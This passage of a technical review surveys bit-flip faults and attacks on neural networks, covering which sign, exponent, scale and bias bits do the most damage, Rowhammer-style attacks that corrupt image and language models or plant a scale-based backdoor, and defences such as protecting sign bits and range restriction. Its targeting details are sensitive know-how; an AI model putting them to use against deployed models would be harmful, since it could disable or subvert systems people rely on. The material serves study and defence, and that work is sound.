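|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 99.9% |

ResNet-50 is unusual in this respect. Across all 48 models, the random input changes the counts very little, and in some models it leads to a less damaging choice of flips. In ViT-B/16, an image model built like a language model, the first flip reduces accuracy by 97.2% without the input and by only 17.2% with it.

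Some of these numbers may be unreliable. After eight flips without the input, ResNet-50's loss is 40.8% in the full results but 99.7% in a comparison with other attacks. The figures for EfficientNet-B6, one of the 27 models in the first row, are so round (30.0, 45.0, 55.0 and so on) that they may be estimates. Neither problem affects the conclusion that a few sign flips can ruin many image classifiers.

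There is weaker evidence that sign flips usually do more damage than exponent flips in image models. Galil and colleagues compared the two in 11 models, averaging the loss over one to ten flips. Sign flips did more damage in seven models, though by only 0.2 percentage points in one of them, and exponent flips did more in the other four. The comparison may also understate the damage exponent flips can do, because a method that targets large weights will pick any with a magnitude of 2 or more, and flipping the top exponent bit only shrinks those weights.

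### Large weights in early layers

Under a standard approximation, the damage from negating a weight grows with the square of its size. Training leaves a network near a minimum of its error, where changing one weight by a small amount Δ raises the error by about ½HΔ². H is the curvature, which measures how steeply the error rises on either side of the minimum. Deleting a weight w means Δ = −w, so the error rises by about ½Hw². Negating it means Δ = −2w, so the error rises by about 2Hw², four times as much. Negating a weight five times the typical size therefore does about 25 times the typical damage if the curvature is the same.

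The approximation holds only for small changes, so it can help rank weights but can't predict a collapse to 0.2% accuracy. It accounts for the weight's position only through H.

In ShuffleNetV2, another small classifier, the effect of a sign flip depends heavily on which layer the weight is in. The network's largest weights are mostly in its later layers. When Galil and colleagues negated the largest weight in the network, accuracy fell by 0.13% in relative terms. When they instead negated the largest weight in the first ten layers, it fell by 93.9%. Five sign flips in the last five layers reduced accuracy by only 1.14%.

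The first layers of an image classifier detect simple features such as edges, which all later layers use. A typical filter for horizontal edges looks at a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. It multiplies the top row by 1, 2 and 1, ignores the middle row, and multiplies the bottom row by −1, −2 and −1. With a brightness of 1 for bright pixels and 0 for dark ones, its sums are:

| Filter | Evenly bright patch | Only the top row bright |
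|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom-left −1 negated | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom-left −1 and top-left 1 both negated | 0 | 2 |

The intact filter gives 0 wherever the brightness is uniform, so a positive sum indicates an edge. After one flip, every uniformly bright area also gives a positive sum, and the later layers receive false signs of edges. A second flip in the same filter cancels that error, and the filter detects edges again at half strength.

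Galil and colleagues found the same cancellation in real networks. In MobileNetV3-Large, two sign flips caused a relative drop of 81.3%. A third flip in a filter they had already damaged reduced the drop to 47.0%, while one in a different filter raised it to 94.0%. The damage from several flips therefore isn't the sum of the damage from each, and their method allows at most one flip per filter in image models.

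The damage also affects other tasks that use the same features. Mask R-CNN finds and outlines objects in a photograph, using an image classifier such as ResNet-50 as its first stage. One sign flip in that stage lowered Mask R-CNN's average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, from 0.38 to 0.01. In one example, a damaged model still outlined a dog accurately but gave it the wrong label.

### Sign flips in language models

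Galil and colleagues also tested three language models on 50 mathematics problems. The table gives the number of sign flips that reduced each model's accuracy by at least 90% relative to its original accuracy, with the remaining accuracy in brackets. Each result is for the more vulnerable set of layers, either the first five blocks or the whole network.

| Model | Layers | Accuracy before | Flips, no input | Flips, one random input |
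|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | First five blocks | 78% | 2 (0%) | 4 (0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | All | 86% | 14 (0%) | 4 (4%) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | First five blocks | 94% | 32 (0%) | 17 (0%) |

Early layers are not always the most vulnerable part of a language model. In Qwen3-4B, 30 bit flips in the first five blocks, chosen without using any input, reduced its accuracy by only 2.3%.

Exponent flips were more dangerous than sign flips. Flipping one chosen top exponent bit in the first five blocks reduced each of the three models' scores to 0%. Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 70% after 27 random sign flips in those blocks, but only 6% after one random flip of a top exponent bit.

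Flipping two sign bits, one in a layer 1 expert and one in a layer 3 expert, made Qwen3-30B-A3B repeat "I'm going to help you with the solution" over and over. This collapse is surprising because the model sends each token through only a few of its many experts.

The two experts that the sign flips hit both produce extremely large outputs. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) looks for such "super experts", and *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) lists three in Qwen3-30B-A3B, including these two, whose largest outputs were 456 and 428. Negating a large weight that helps produce such an output could remove or reverse it, much as an int8 flip does great damage when the weight's input is an outlier. Neither paper tests bit flips, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

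A damaged expert can also affect tokens that never pass through it. In one example with a single exponent flip, the model sent only 4.14% of the tokens through the damaged expert, but the answer was gibberish from the first word. The model had used that expert while reading the question, and every later token could draw on the corrupted activations.

### Sign bits in integer weights

In two's complement, flipping the sign bit of a large weight brings it close to zero, so a code of 120 becomes −8. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati et al., 2024) describes B3FA, an attack on quantized image classifiers that, like Deep Neural Lesion, favours large weights and needs no data. B3FA suppresses a feature by nearly removing its largest weights, whereas Deep Neural Lesion reverses their signs.

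Bit flips that remove a few large weights can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In an 8-bit MobileNetV2 that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, 20 such flips lowered accuracy from 69.8% to about 8%, even though the attacker knew only 80% of the weight bits. MobileNetV2 may be especially easy to damage because many of its filters have only nine weights, so each weight makes up a large part of the filter's sum. In a ResNet50 trained on the same photographs, 100 flips lowered accuracy from 76% to around 40% when the attacker knew 60% of the weight bits.

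Ghavami and colleagues reduced the accuracy of 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit versions of MobileNetV2 to below 10% when they knew at least 80% of the weight bits. The number of bits per weight made little difference, as would be expected, since flipping the top bit changes a weight by nearly the same amount at all three widths.

B3FA did much worse in a later comparison. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) ran it on six quantized image and audio classifiers in simulated memory where few bits could flip. They gave the attacker 90% of the weight bits and let it choose 32 sign bits. No run caused a relative accuracy drop of 10% or more.

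That result reflects the memory more than the sign bits, because B3FA chooses its bits without knowing which ones the memory can flip, and few of the 32 flipped. Those few int8 sign flips did little harm, but the comparison doesn't show what all 32 would have done. Abumandour and colleagues, who present a rival attack in the same work, tested their own attack but not B3FA under conditions where every chosen bit flips.

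The difference between removing and negating a weight may also help explain why only one of the 192 bits that Deep Neural Lesion chose did noticeable damage in Wang and colleagues' tests of int8 language models. If those were top bits of the largest weights, each flip would have moved its weight close to zero, changing it by about half as much as negation would. However, Wang and colleagues flipped the bits one at a time, and without any input the method needed at least two flips even in the floating-point language models.

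### Protecting a few sign bits

Because so few sign bits are critical, Galil and colleagues propose protecting only the sign bits of the weights their method ranks highest, using either extra copies or an error-correcting code. They tested this protection against the attack by Rakin and colleagues. The table shows the average relative drop in accuracy with up to ten flips.

| Model | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
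|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |

Protecting 1% of the weights nearly stops the attack in three of the models, but MobileNetV2 still loses 44% of its accuracy. The researchers nonetheless claim that this protection nearly stops the attack in every model they tried. For ResNet-50, 1% is about 250,000 weights, so one extra copy of their sign bits takes only about 31 kilobytes.

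In the sixteen networks that 100,000 random sign flips badly damaged, protecting the largest 1% of weights prevented much of the harm, while protecting a random 20% barely helped. Random sign flips therefore seem to do most of their damage through the same few large weights that an attacker would choose. Protecting sign bits still leaves the exponent bits exposed, which are more dangerous in language models.

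A check on the range of the weights would miss a sign flip. In a layer whose weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, a weight that changes from 0.5 to −0.5 is still within range. The int8 flips in B3FA also leave their weights inside the layer's range, usually closer to zero than before. A format with a narrow range, or a scale that keeps weights within a layer's limits, prevents enormous weights, but damage from changes within the range remains possible in any signed format.

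## Scales, biases and normalization weights in quantized models

The limits on int8, FP8 and FP4 weights hold only while the scale is intact. The scale is also stored, often as a floating-point number, so a bit flip can multiply it as it can a float32 weight. Quantized models also keep small high-precision tensors in 16 or 32 bits. The main ones are biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, and normalization weights, which multiply each activation after normalization.

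| Part | Usual format | What one flip affects |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | float32, float16 or an 8-bit float | every weight that shares the scale |
| Zero point | integer, often 8 bits | every weight that shares the zero point |
| Bias | int32 or floating point | one channel, on every input |
| Normalization weight | float32 or a 16-bit float | one channel, on every input |

Scales, biases and normalization weights are so few that storing them in fewer bits would save little memory, and it would reduce accuracy. Abumandour and colleagues explain this for biases. An int8 layer multiplies weight codes by activation codes and adds up the products in a 32-bit integer, because the total would overflow a smaller one. The real value of the total is this integer times the weight scale times the activation scale. If the bias is an int32 code with the same combined scale, the processor can add it to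 the total directly. Rounding the bias to 8 bits would add the same error to every output of its channel.

Google's TFLite stores the biases of quantized layers as int32, while PyTorch keeps them in floating point. The official GGUF files of the language models Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 keep normalization weights in float32.

### An error that a whole layer shares

Bacellar and colleagues analyse a layer with one scale s and one zero point z. With codes c₁ to cₙ, each sum is

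y = s × Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − z)

Their Theorem 3 covers flips in the codes alone:

E[(y′ − y)²] = s² × Σ xᵢ² Var(cᵢ′) + s² × (Σ xᵢ(E[cᵢ′] − cᵢ))²

Var means the variance. This is the error for plain integers multiplied by s², the calculation behind the earlier int8 figures.

Theorem 4 lets the scale and zero point flip as well. The damaged sum is then s′ × Σ xᵢ(cᵢ′ − z′), and the part after s′ has the variance

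Σ xᵢ² Var(cᵢ′) + (Σ xᵢ)² Var(z′)

A wrong zero point shifts every weight in the same direction, whereas errors in separate codes partly cancel. The zero point's contribution to the output variance is therefore proportional to (Σ xᵢ)², which can be far larger than the Σ xᵢ² that applies to the codes. With 4,096 inputs of 1, (Σ xᵢ)² is about 16.8 million and Σ xᵢ² is 4,096. An 8-bit zero point has the same variance as an 8-bit code, so in this example it contributes 4,096 times as much variance as all the codes together.

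In the example layer, where one step is 0.003937, flipping the top bit of the zero point moves every weight by 0.504. A sum over 4,096 inputs of 1 usually has a magnitude of about 6, but this flip shifts it by about 2,064. If the inputs are negative as often as positive, their contributions to the shift mostly cancel, leaving a shift of about 32, which is still five times the sum's usual magnitude. Quantizers that fix the zero point at 0 don't store it, so they can't have this error.

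A flip in the scale alone has a simpler effect:

y′ = (s′/s) × y

A bit flip in a layer's scale changes every sum in the layer by the same factor. A plain ReLU classifier can tolerate a moderate factor because the factor carries through to all the logits, so the highest one stays the highest unless the biases, which don't grow with the sums, change the order. Other models are more vulnerable. In a language model, every layer adds its output to the same running total, so the proportions between layers matter. Integer-only software clips each layer's output to a fixed range, which larger sums would often exceed.

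A flip in the top exponent bit of a float32 scale would break any model, because it multiplies the scale by 2^128 and every sum with a magnitude of 1 or more becomes infinite.

Bacellar and colleagues rank layer-wise quantization as less robust than plain integers but more robust than floating point, since most random flips still land in the codes. Their experiments used layer-wise quantization but may not have tested flips in the scales or zero points, because their description of the fault injection mentions only weights and lookup tables. If the scales and zero points were included, at 32 bits per scale and 8 bits per zero point, the standard two-layer network had 80 such bits. At an error rate of one in a thousand, at least one of them would flip in about one trial in 13.

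### How often random flips hit a scale

Let n weights of B bits share a scale of b_s bits and a zero point of b_z bits. The chance that a random flip lands in the scale or zero point is

(b_s + b_z) / (nB + b_s + b_z)

Bacellar and colleagues use this formula for whole layers, but it applies equally to block-scaled formats, which have a scale for each short run of weights. MXFP4, from the Open Compute Project's standard, has an 8-bit scale for each run of 32 FP4 weights. NVFP4 has one for each run of 16. Two of the simplest GGUF formats, Q8_0 and Q4_0, store a float16 scale with every 32 integer codes, which are 8 bits each in Q8_0 and 4 bits each in Q4_0. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) use a coarser scheme for int8 language models, with one float32 scale per output channel.

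| Format | Weights per scale | Bits in scale and zero point | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Int8, one scale per layer | 1,000,000 | 32 + 8 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Int8, one scale per output channel | 4,096 | 32 | 1 in 1,025 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 8 | 1 in 17 |
| GGUF Q8_0 | 32 | 16 | 1 in 17 |
| GGUF Q4_0 | 32 | 16 | 1 in 9 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8 | 1 in 9 |

Smaller groups make damaged scales more common, but each damaged scale affects fewer weights, so group size doesn't change the expected number of affected weights. For 7 billion weights and a bit error rate of one in a billion, MXFP4 has an expected 1.75 flipped scale bits, each affecting 32 weights, or 56 weights in all. Int8 with one scale and zero point per million weights has an expected 0.00028 flipped bits in those values, each affecting a million weights, or 280 in all. The int8 total is five times higher entirely because each group's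 scale and zero point take up 40 bits, while an MXFP4 scale takes up 8.

How a flip changes those weights depends on the scale's format. The examples below follow from the format definitions, and each uses a run whose largest weight is 0.1.

### MX scales

An MX scale has eight exponent bits and no sign or mantissa. If the bits hold the number e, the scale is 2^(e − 127). For the example run, an MXFP4 quantizer chooses a scale of 2^−6, or 0.0156. The weight 0.02 divided by this scale is 1.28, which rounds to 1.5 and decodes to 0.0234. The largest weight is stored as 6 and decodes to 0.094.

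The stored exponent is 121, or 01111001, the same eight bits as the exponent field of 0.02 in float32. Each flip therefore has the same effect as in float32, except that it applies to all 32 weights at once. Flipping the top bit multiplies the run by 2^128, which turns 0.0234 into 8.0 × 10^36 and 0.094 into 3.2 × 10^37. So MXFP4 has float32's worst case even though no FP4 number exceeds 6. (A scale of exactly 1 would become NaN, but that scale belongs to runs with weights of 4 or more.)

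The worst case, a flip in the top exponent bit, is at least rarer in MXFP4 than in bfloat16. In MXFP4, 32 weights share one scale, so there is only one such bit for every 32 weights. At the same error rate, the expected number of these flips in the 7-billion-weight model is 0.22, compared with seven in bfloat16. A single random flip has a 1 in 136 chance of hitting a top exponent bit in MXFP4 and a 1 in 16 chance in bfloat16.

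Five of the other seven flips shrink the run, four of them to almost nothing. Shrinking one run has little effect on a long sum. With 4,096 inputs of about 1 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, a run of 32 contributes about 0.6 to a sum of about 6. Flipping the bit worth 4 is more serious because it multiplies the run by 16, raising its contribution to about 9, more than the whole undamaged sum.

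### The two scales of NVFP4

NVFP4 multiplies each FP4 number by an E4M3 scale for its run and by a float32 scale for the whole tensor. A common recipe chooses the tensor scale so that the run containing the tensor's largest weight gets a scale of 448, the E4M3 maximum. The largest weight in the example layer is 0.5, so the tensor scale is 0.5 / (6 × 448) ≈ 0.000186.

The example run then needs a run scale of 89.6, which rounds to 88. Its exponent field is 1101, so the top exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it divides the run by 256. The largest increase comes from flipping the exponent bit worth 2, which multiplies the run by 4 and raises its largest weight from 0.098 to 0.39. No finite run scale exceeds 448, so flipping any single bit of this one keeps the weights within the layer's range of ±0.5. Scaled FP8 weights are protected for the same reason.

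The same exception applies here. The run that contains the tensor's largest weight has a scale of 448, which is one bit away from NaN, so flipping the scale's last mantissa bit turns all 16 weights into NaN. Run scales are always positive, so their sign bit is unnecessary. Flipping it negates the whole run if the hardware reads that bit and has no effect otherwise.

The float32 tensor scale has no such limit. Its top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies every weight in the tensor by 2^128. A random flip will almost never hit one of these bits, because a model with a thousand quantized tensors and 7 billion weights has only a thousand of them among about 31.5 billion bits. However, they are obvious targets for an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

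### Float16 scales in GGUF files

In Q8_0 the example run has a scale of 0.1 / 127 ≈ 0.000787. Its float16 exponent field is 00100, and flipping each bit gives:

| Bit value | Stored bit | Run multiplied by | Largest weight becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 65,536 | 6,554 |
| 8 | 0 | 256 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 1 | about 1/21 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

Because float16 has a narrower exponent, a flip can multiply a scale by at most 2^16, far less than in an MX scale. But scales are usually much smaller than weights, so more of their exponent bits are 0 and more flips enlarge them. For example, the exponent bit worth 8 is 1 in a float16 weight of 0.02, so flipping it shrinks the weight. That bit is 0 in this scale, so flipping it makes 32 weights 256 times as large.

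### Attacks on scales and the cost of protection

An attacker can change a quantized model's scales to plant a backdoor as well as to destroy the model. *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a backdoor attack on quantized vision transformers, which are image models built like language models. According to the paper, earlier backdoor attacks on these models needed many flips, packed too closely together for Rowhammer to produce in practice. Bacellar and colleagues list this work among defences, but it describes an attack.

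Liu and Chen write that existing protections against chosen bit flips are still insufficient when the target is a scale. Their own defence is for int8 weight codes, and their tests of it exclude scales, normalization weights and word embeddings.

A model could protect its scales and zero points from single flips by storing three copies of each and taking a majority vote on every bit. For coarse scales this takes little memory. With one scale and zero point per million int8 weights, the two extra copies add 0.001% to the layer's size. Theorem 3 would then describe the layer almost exactly, since only the codes would still be exposed to single flips. The same method adds about 12% to the size of an MXFP4 model and 22% to that of an NVFP4 model. Storing three copies of only the top bit of each MXFP4 scale would add about 1.5%, and no single flip could then change a scale by a factor of 2^128.

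### What a flip does to a bias

Flipping the bit worth 2^k in an int32 bias moves the bias by its scale × 2^k, whatever value it had before. Suppose the example layer has an activation scale of 0.02. The bias scale is then 0.003937 × 0.02 ≈ 0.000079, and the possible changes run from negligible to enormous:

| Bit flipped (counting from 0) | Change in the bias |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00008 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
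| 15 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 83 |
| 30 | 85,000 |
| 31 (sign) | 169,000 |

If the sum usually has a magnitude of about 6, flipping any of the top 15 bits of the bias changes the result by more than that. Nearly half of the bias's bits are therefore dangerous, compared with one in 32 for a float32 weight. A bit flip can change an int8 weight in this layer by at most 0.504.

A bias also isn't multiplied by an input, so a damaged one shifts its channel at every position of every image. Integer-only software clips the result to the int8 activation range, so the channel ends up stuck at one end of it. In two's complement, the unused high bits of a small positive bias are 0s, so flipping any of them except the sign bit pushes the channel to its maximum. In a small negative bias they are 1s, so the same flip pushes the channel down and a ReLU leaves it at zero, which is usually the milder fault.

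### Damage in the small tensors

Abumandour and colleagues compared bit flips in the bias and int8 tensors of six quantized convolutional networks (CNNs), which classify small photographs, detect people or recognize spoken commands. In each trial they flipped one random bit in a tensor and recorded the squared change in the logits, then averaged over 200 trials per tensor. This average was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor as for the median int8 tensor, depending on the network. Because the changes are squared, the typical change in the logits themselves is more like 8 to 110 times as large.

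Errors from flips in high-precision tensors also spread further than those from flips in int8 tensors. In ResNet18, a random flip in a high-precision tensor changed a median of 54% of intermediate activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an int8 tensor. Accuracy fell by a median of 75 percentage points for high-precision tensors and 0 for int8 tensors. The 75-point drop is larger than the bias example would suggest, since about half of the bits in that bias hardly matter. One possible reason is that several operations can share an int32 tensor, so one flip can affect them all.

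Random flips across a whole model rarely hit these tensors, because the int8 tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the bits in the six networks. In five of the networks, 64 random flips barely changed the median accuracy. The sixth, a speech network called DS-CNN with only 22,600 parameters, has 9.7% of its bits in int32 tensors, so about six of the 64 flips land there. Its accuracy fell to chance in 33.4% of runs.

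The same 64 random flips brought four 8-bit language models to chance accuracy in at most 12.5% of runs. Normalization weights and biases can't account for that rate, because they hold less than 0.04% of the bits, and 64 flips would hit one of them in at most about 2.5% of runs. Scales might account for it, because if the models used Q8_0, the flips would hit the top exponent bit of at least one scale in about 21% of runs. This is only a guess, because Abumandour and colleagues don't report scales separately from codes.

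### Ten models brought to chance accuracy

Their attack, CoarseHammer, flips random bits within the high-precision tensors. The attacker chooses the tensors by size and bit width but doesn't choose the bit, and needs no weights, gradients or data. In the CNNs the targets are int32 tensors, and in the language models they are normalization weights and attention biases. These are the results when every attempted flip succeeds:

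| | Six CNNs | Four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 22,600 to 23.5 million | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Runs per model | 1,000 | 200 |
| Most flips allowed | 32 | 64 |
| Lowest rate of reaching chance accuracy | 89.8% | 81.5% |
| Median flips in the hardest model (successful runs) | 14 (ResNet50) | 24 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |

In four of the CNNs, the median successful run took two to four flips. The method of Rakin and colleagues, which reads the weights and picks the best bits, needed 6 to 19 flips to reduce the same four networks to chance accuracy, so choosing the right tensor mattered more than choosing the right bit. Abumandour and colleagues note that earlier work, including Hong and colleagues', had dismissed biases as too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely.

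The language-model results resemble those of float32 weights. If the target tensors were in float32 and only the top exponent bit of each value did harm, 64 random flips would include at least one such bit in 87% of runs, and the median successful run would need 18 flips. The lowest observed success rate (81.5%) and the highest observed median (24 flips) are close to these figures.

Normalization weights may also be unusually likely to become infinity or NaN, because training usually starts them at 1, the bottom of the range in which flipping the top exponent bit has that result. If one channel is NaN after normalization, every sum in the next layer becomes NaN, for every token.

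Using fewer bits for the weights doesn't help, because the biases and normalization weights stay as they are:

| Model | Weight format | Runs reaching chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 6 bits | 98.1% |
| ResNet8 | 4 bits | 98.7% |
| ResNet18 | 6 bits | 97.1% |
| ResNet18 | 4 bits | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GGUF Q6_K (mostly 6 bits) | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GGUF Q4_K_M (mostly 4 bits) | 96% |

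Further training only partly protects a network from bias flips. Abumandour and colleagues trained the six CNNs for 50 more epochs (passes through the training data) and flipped up to four bits at the start of each. The training changed up to 40.1% of the int8 weights, which would disrupt an attack that relies on particular weight values. A bias flip causes the same change whatever the stored value, so the attack still worked. Accuracy fell to chance in every run on four of the networks. In ResNet18 and ResNet50, the training repaired some of the damage between flips, and accuracy fell to chance in 92% of ResNet18 runs and 44% of ResNet50 runs.

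Several published defences protect only the weights. One adds error correction to the weights but leaves int32 biases exposed, and another monitors the top bits of int8 codes. Protecting the small tensors as well should take little extra memory in a large model. Two extra copies of everything outside the 8-bit weights would add less than 0.08% to the size of each of the four language models, but about 19% to DS-CNN.

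### The GGUF single-bit study

GGUF files seem vulnerable to bit flips. Yan, Lu and colleagues (October 2025) report in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that one chosen flip can make a language model state falsehoods, reason badly or produce harmful text, and that accuracy can fall from 73.5% to 0%. They demonstrated the attack on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in Q4_K_M format.

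The work doesn't identify what kind of number the fatal bits belonged to. Its method for ranking bits treats a model as 16 bits per parameter, which doesn't match Q4_K_M. That format stores most weights in groups of 256, and each group takes up 144 bytes:

| Contents | Bytes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 256 four-bit codes | 128 | 8 in 9 |
| Small integer scales and offsets for eight runs of 32 | 12 | 1 in 12 |
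| Two float16 numbers that multiply those scales and offsets | 4 | 1 in 36 |

Flipping the top exponent bit of the float16 number for the scales can multiply the scale part of all 256 weights by 65,536. Flipping a bit in a code moves one weight by at most 8 of the 15 steps in its run's range. If one flip drops accuracy to 0%, it is therefore more likely to be in a float16 scale or a float32 normalization weight than in a code, though a flip in a code that multiplies an outlier activation could also be the cause.

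Yan and colleagues report results only by region of the file. Flips in the header or metadata, which describe the file's layout, left the model unable to run. Among the tensors, flips in the attention layers most often led to harmful text (82.4%), and flips in the word embeddings most often led to factual errors (71.5%). Both of these tensor regions contain codes and scales, so the results don't show how the effects of flips in codes differ from those of flips in scales.

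The figures also need some caution because the text and the results table disagree. In the text, the output layer has the highest rate of degraded reasoning, 68.3%, but the table lists that figure for the feed-forward layers and 53.7% for the output layer. The main comparison is described in units of 500 flips, so it is unclear whether every figure is for a single flip. The most striking answer, an argument for exterminating humanity, was a response to a prompt requesting that argument.

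## Limiting the range of weights and activations

A flip in the top exponent bit does its damage by producing a number far larger than any the model normally uses. Software that knows the normal range can force such a number back inside it. Researchers use the word "clipping" for three different ways of limiting a range:

| Method | What it stores | What happens to a value beyond the limit | Main cost |
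|---|---|---|---|
| Weight check | the largest weight in each tensor | software replaces the weight with the limit or with zero | reading all the weights again |
| Activation limit | the largest normal activation in each layer or channel | the layer outputs the limit instead | a comparison for every activation, on every input |
| Weight clipping in training | nothing beyond the finished weights | training moves the weight back to the limit after each update | retraining and a little accuracy |

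Weight checks and activation limits both count as range restriction because they act on a finished model after a bit has flipped. Weight clipping acts only during training. It gives a float32 model almost no protection, since flipping the top exponent bit still makes a small weight enormous. It can help when the model is then converted to a format such as int8, whose scale depends on the largest weight.

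### Checking stored weights

In the example layer, whose largest weight is 0.5, a check treats anything outside ±0.5 as damaged. If it finds 6.8 × 10^36 where 0.02 used to be and replaces it with 0.5, the weight has changed by 0.48. The worst int8 flip changes the same weight by 0.504. Applying the earlier formulas to the weight 0.02, at a small bit error rate p, shows how closely a checked float32 weight resembles an int8 one:

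| Storage | Expected squared error, per unit of x² |
|---|---|
| float32, no check | 5 × 10^73 p |
| float32, damaged weight replaced with ±0.5 | 0.33p |
| float32, damaged weight replaced with 0 | 0.10p |
| int8 | 0.34p |

Zero is usually the better replacement because most weights are close to it. If the weights follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, replacing a random weight with zero gives an average squared error of 0.01, compared with about 0.18 for replacing it with ±0.5 and keeping its sign. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier chip design that detects memory faults directly and reads faulty data as zero.

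A program that looks for weights larger than the limit will miss NaN, because any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. The program has to test whether each weight is within the limit and flag those that fail.

A separate check of a language model's 7 billion bfloat16 weights reads 14 GB from memory, about as much as the model reads to generate one token if every token uses all the weights. The check finds only flips that have already happened, so software has to repeat it.

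A bit flip can damage the recorded limit, just as it can damage a scale. If a flip in the exponent bit worth 64 changes a limit from 0.5 to 2.7 × 10^−20, the check will replace nearly every weight in the layer. Limits therefore need extra copies, which take little memory because there are few limits.

### How an activation limit contains an error

An activation limit reduces a damaged weight's effect on later layers without correcting the weight itself. In the earlier float32 example, one damaged weight produced a sum of 3.4 × 10^36. If the limit is set to the largest activation recorded for the layer, and that value is 10, the affected channel outputs 10 instead. If the next layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, this channel adds about 1 to a sum that normally has a magnitude of about 6. The model loses the information in that channel, but the next layer still receives the information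 in the others.

Bacellar and colleagues compare activation functions in this respect. Let y be the correct sum, ξ the error that bit flips add to it, and f(ξ) the probability density of that error. When y is positive, their Theorem 6 gives the expected squared error after a ReLU as

∫ ξ² f(ξ) dξ (over ξ > −y) + y² × P(ξ ≤ −y)

When y is positive, a positive error passes through ReLU unchanged, so its effect on the activation has no upper limit. A negative error can at most reduce the activation to zero, a change of y. Bacellar and colleagues call the case of negative y symmetric, but there ReLU removes any error too small to make the sum positive and reduces larger errors by the size of y. This reduction is negligible for an error of 10^36.

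Limiting the ReLU's output to A keeps the activation between 0 and A, so the squared error can't exceed A². In the example, A² is 100, compared with a squared error of about 10^73 without the limit.

Some activation functions have a limit built in. The sigmoid

σ(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y/τ))

rises from 0 to 1, and the temperature τ determines how gradually. As τ approaches zero, the curve becomes a step, which outputs 0 for negative sums and 1 for positive ones. Theorem 7 states that the expected squared error then equals the probability that the error changes the sum's sign. Raising a sum from 6 to 10^36 has no effect at all on a step function.

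Bacellar and colleagues class a high-temperature sigmoid as unbounded, with an error of about E[ξ²]/(16τ²). That formula holds only while the sum stays on the nearly straight middle part of the curve. A sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, so its error cannot reach 1. A high temperature still gives poor protection, because it keeps normal outputs close to the midpoint of 0.5. At τ = 100, a sum of 6 gives 0.515, while a sum corrupted to a very large positive value gives 1, which is about 33 times as far from the midpoint.

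In experiments with small float32 networks, those with ReLU failed at the lowest bit error rates and those with step functions at the highest. These networks suit activation limits unusually well because most of their weights come before the activation function. In the standard MNIST network, nearly 99% do, and only the output layer's weights have no limit after them.

### Activation limits in float32 classifiers

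Hong and colleagues tested activation limits on larger networks. ReLU6, a ReLU that never outputs more than 6, can replace the ReLUs of a trained model without retraining. For a version they call ReLU-A, the researchers set each layer's limit to the largest activation they recorded in that layer.

| Model | Activation function | Accuracy before any flip | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
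| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | ReLU6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | ReLU-A | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | ReLU6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | ReLU-A | 64.3% | 12.1% |

ReLU6 lowered accuracy because many normal activations in these models exceed 6. VGG16 lost nearly 26 percentage points of accuracy with ReLU6, yet had almost as many vulnerable parameters as it did with the looser limits. In the smaller MNIST model, however, replacing ReLU with ReLU6 after training cut the share of vulnerable parameters from 50.2% to 2.4%, and training with ReLU6 from the start cut it to 1.4%, without a significant loss of accuracy.

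Accuracy with ReLU-A is unchanged partly because of how the limits are chosen. The researchers suggest finding them on the validation images, and a limit equal to the largest activation those images produce cannot alter any of their activations. New images might occasionally produce activations above the limit.

Hong and colleagues point out that activation limits don't cover the last layer, which has no ReLU after it. This could explain much of the remaining vulnerability in AlexNet, where the last layer holds about 7% of the parameters and roughly half of those are positive. In VGG16, the last layer holds only 3% of the parameters, so most of the remaining vulnerable weights must be in layers that do have limits. Evidently, a channel stuck at its layer's maximum can still reduce accuracy by a tenth.

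If only top exponent bits do harm, limiting the range reduces the chance that a random flip damages AlexNet from 1.5% to 0.17%. But it does little against an attacker who chooses which bit to flip, because the attacker needs only one vulnerable parameter and about 3.2 million of AlexNet's 61 million (5.3%) remain.

### Ranger

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, the best-known version of this defence, which is designed for faults in calculations. The paper focuses mainly on self-driving cars, which have no time to repeat a faulty calculation. Ranger runs a trained model on training data, records the largest values, and automatically inserts limits after selected layers. The default limit is the largest recorded value. A lower limit gives more protection but may reduce accuracy.

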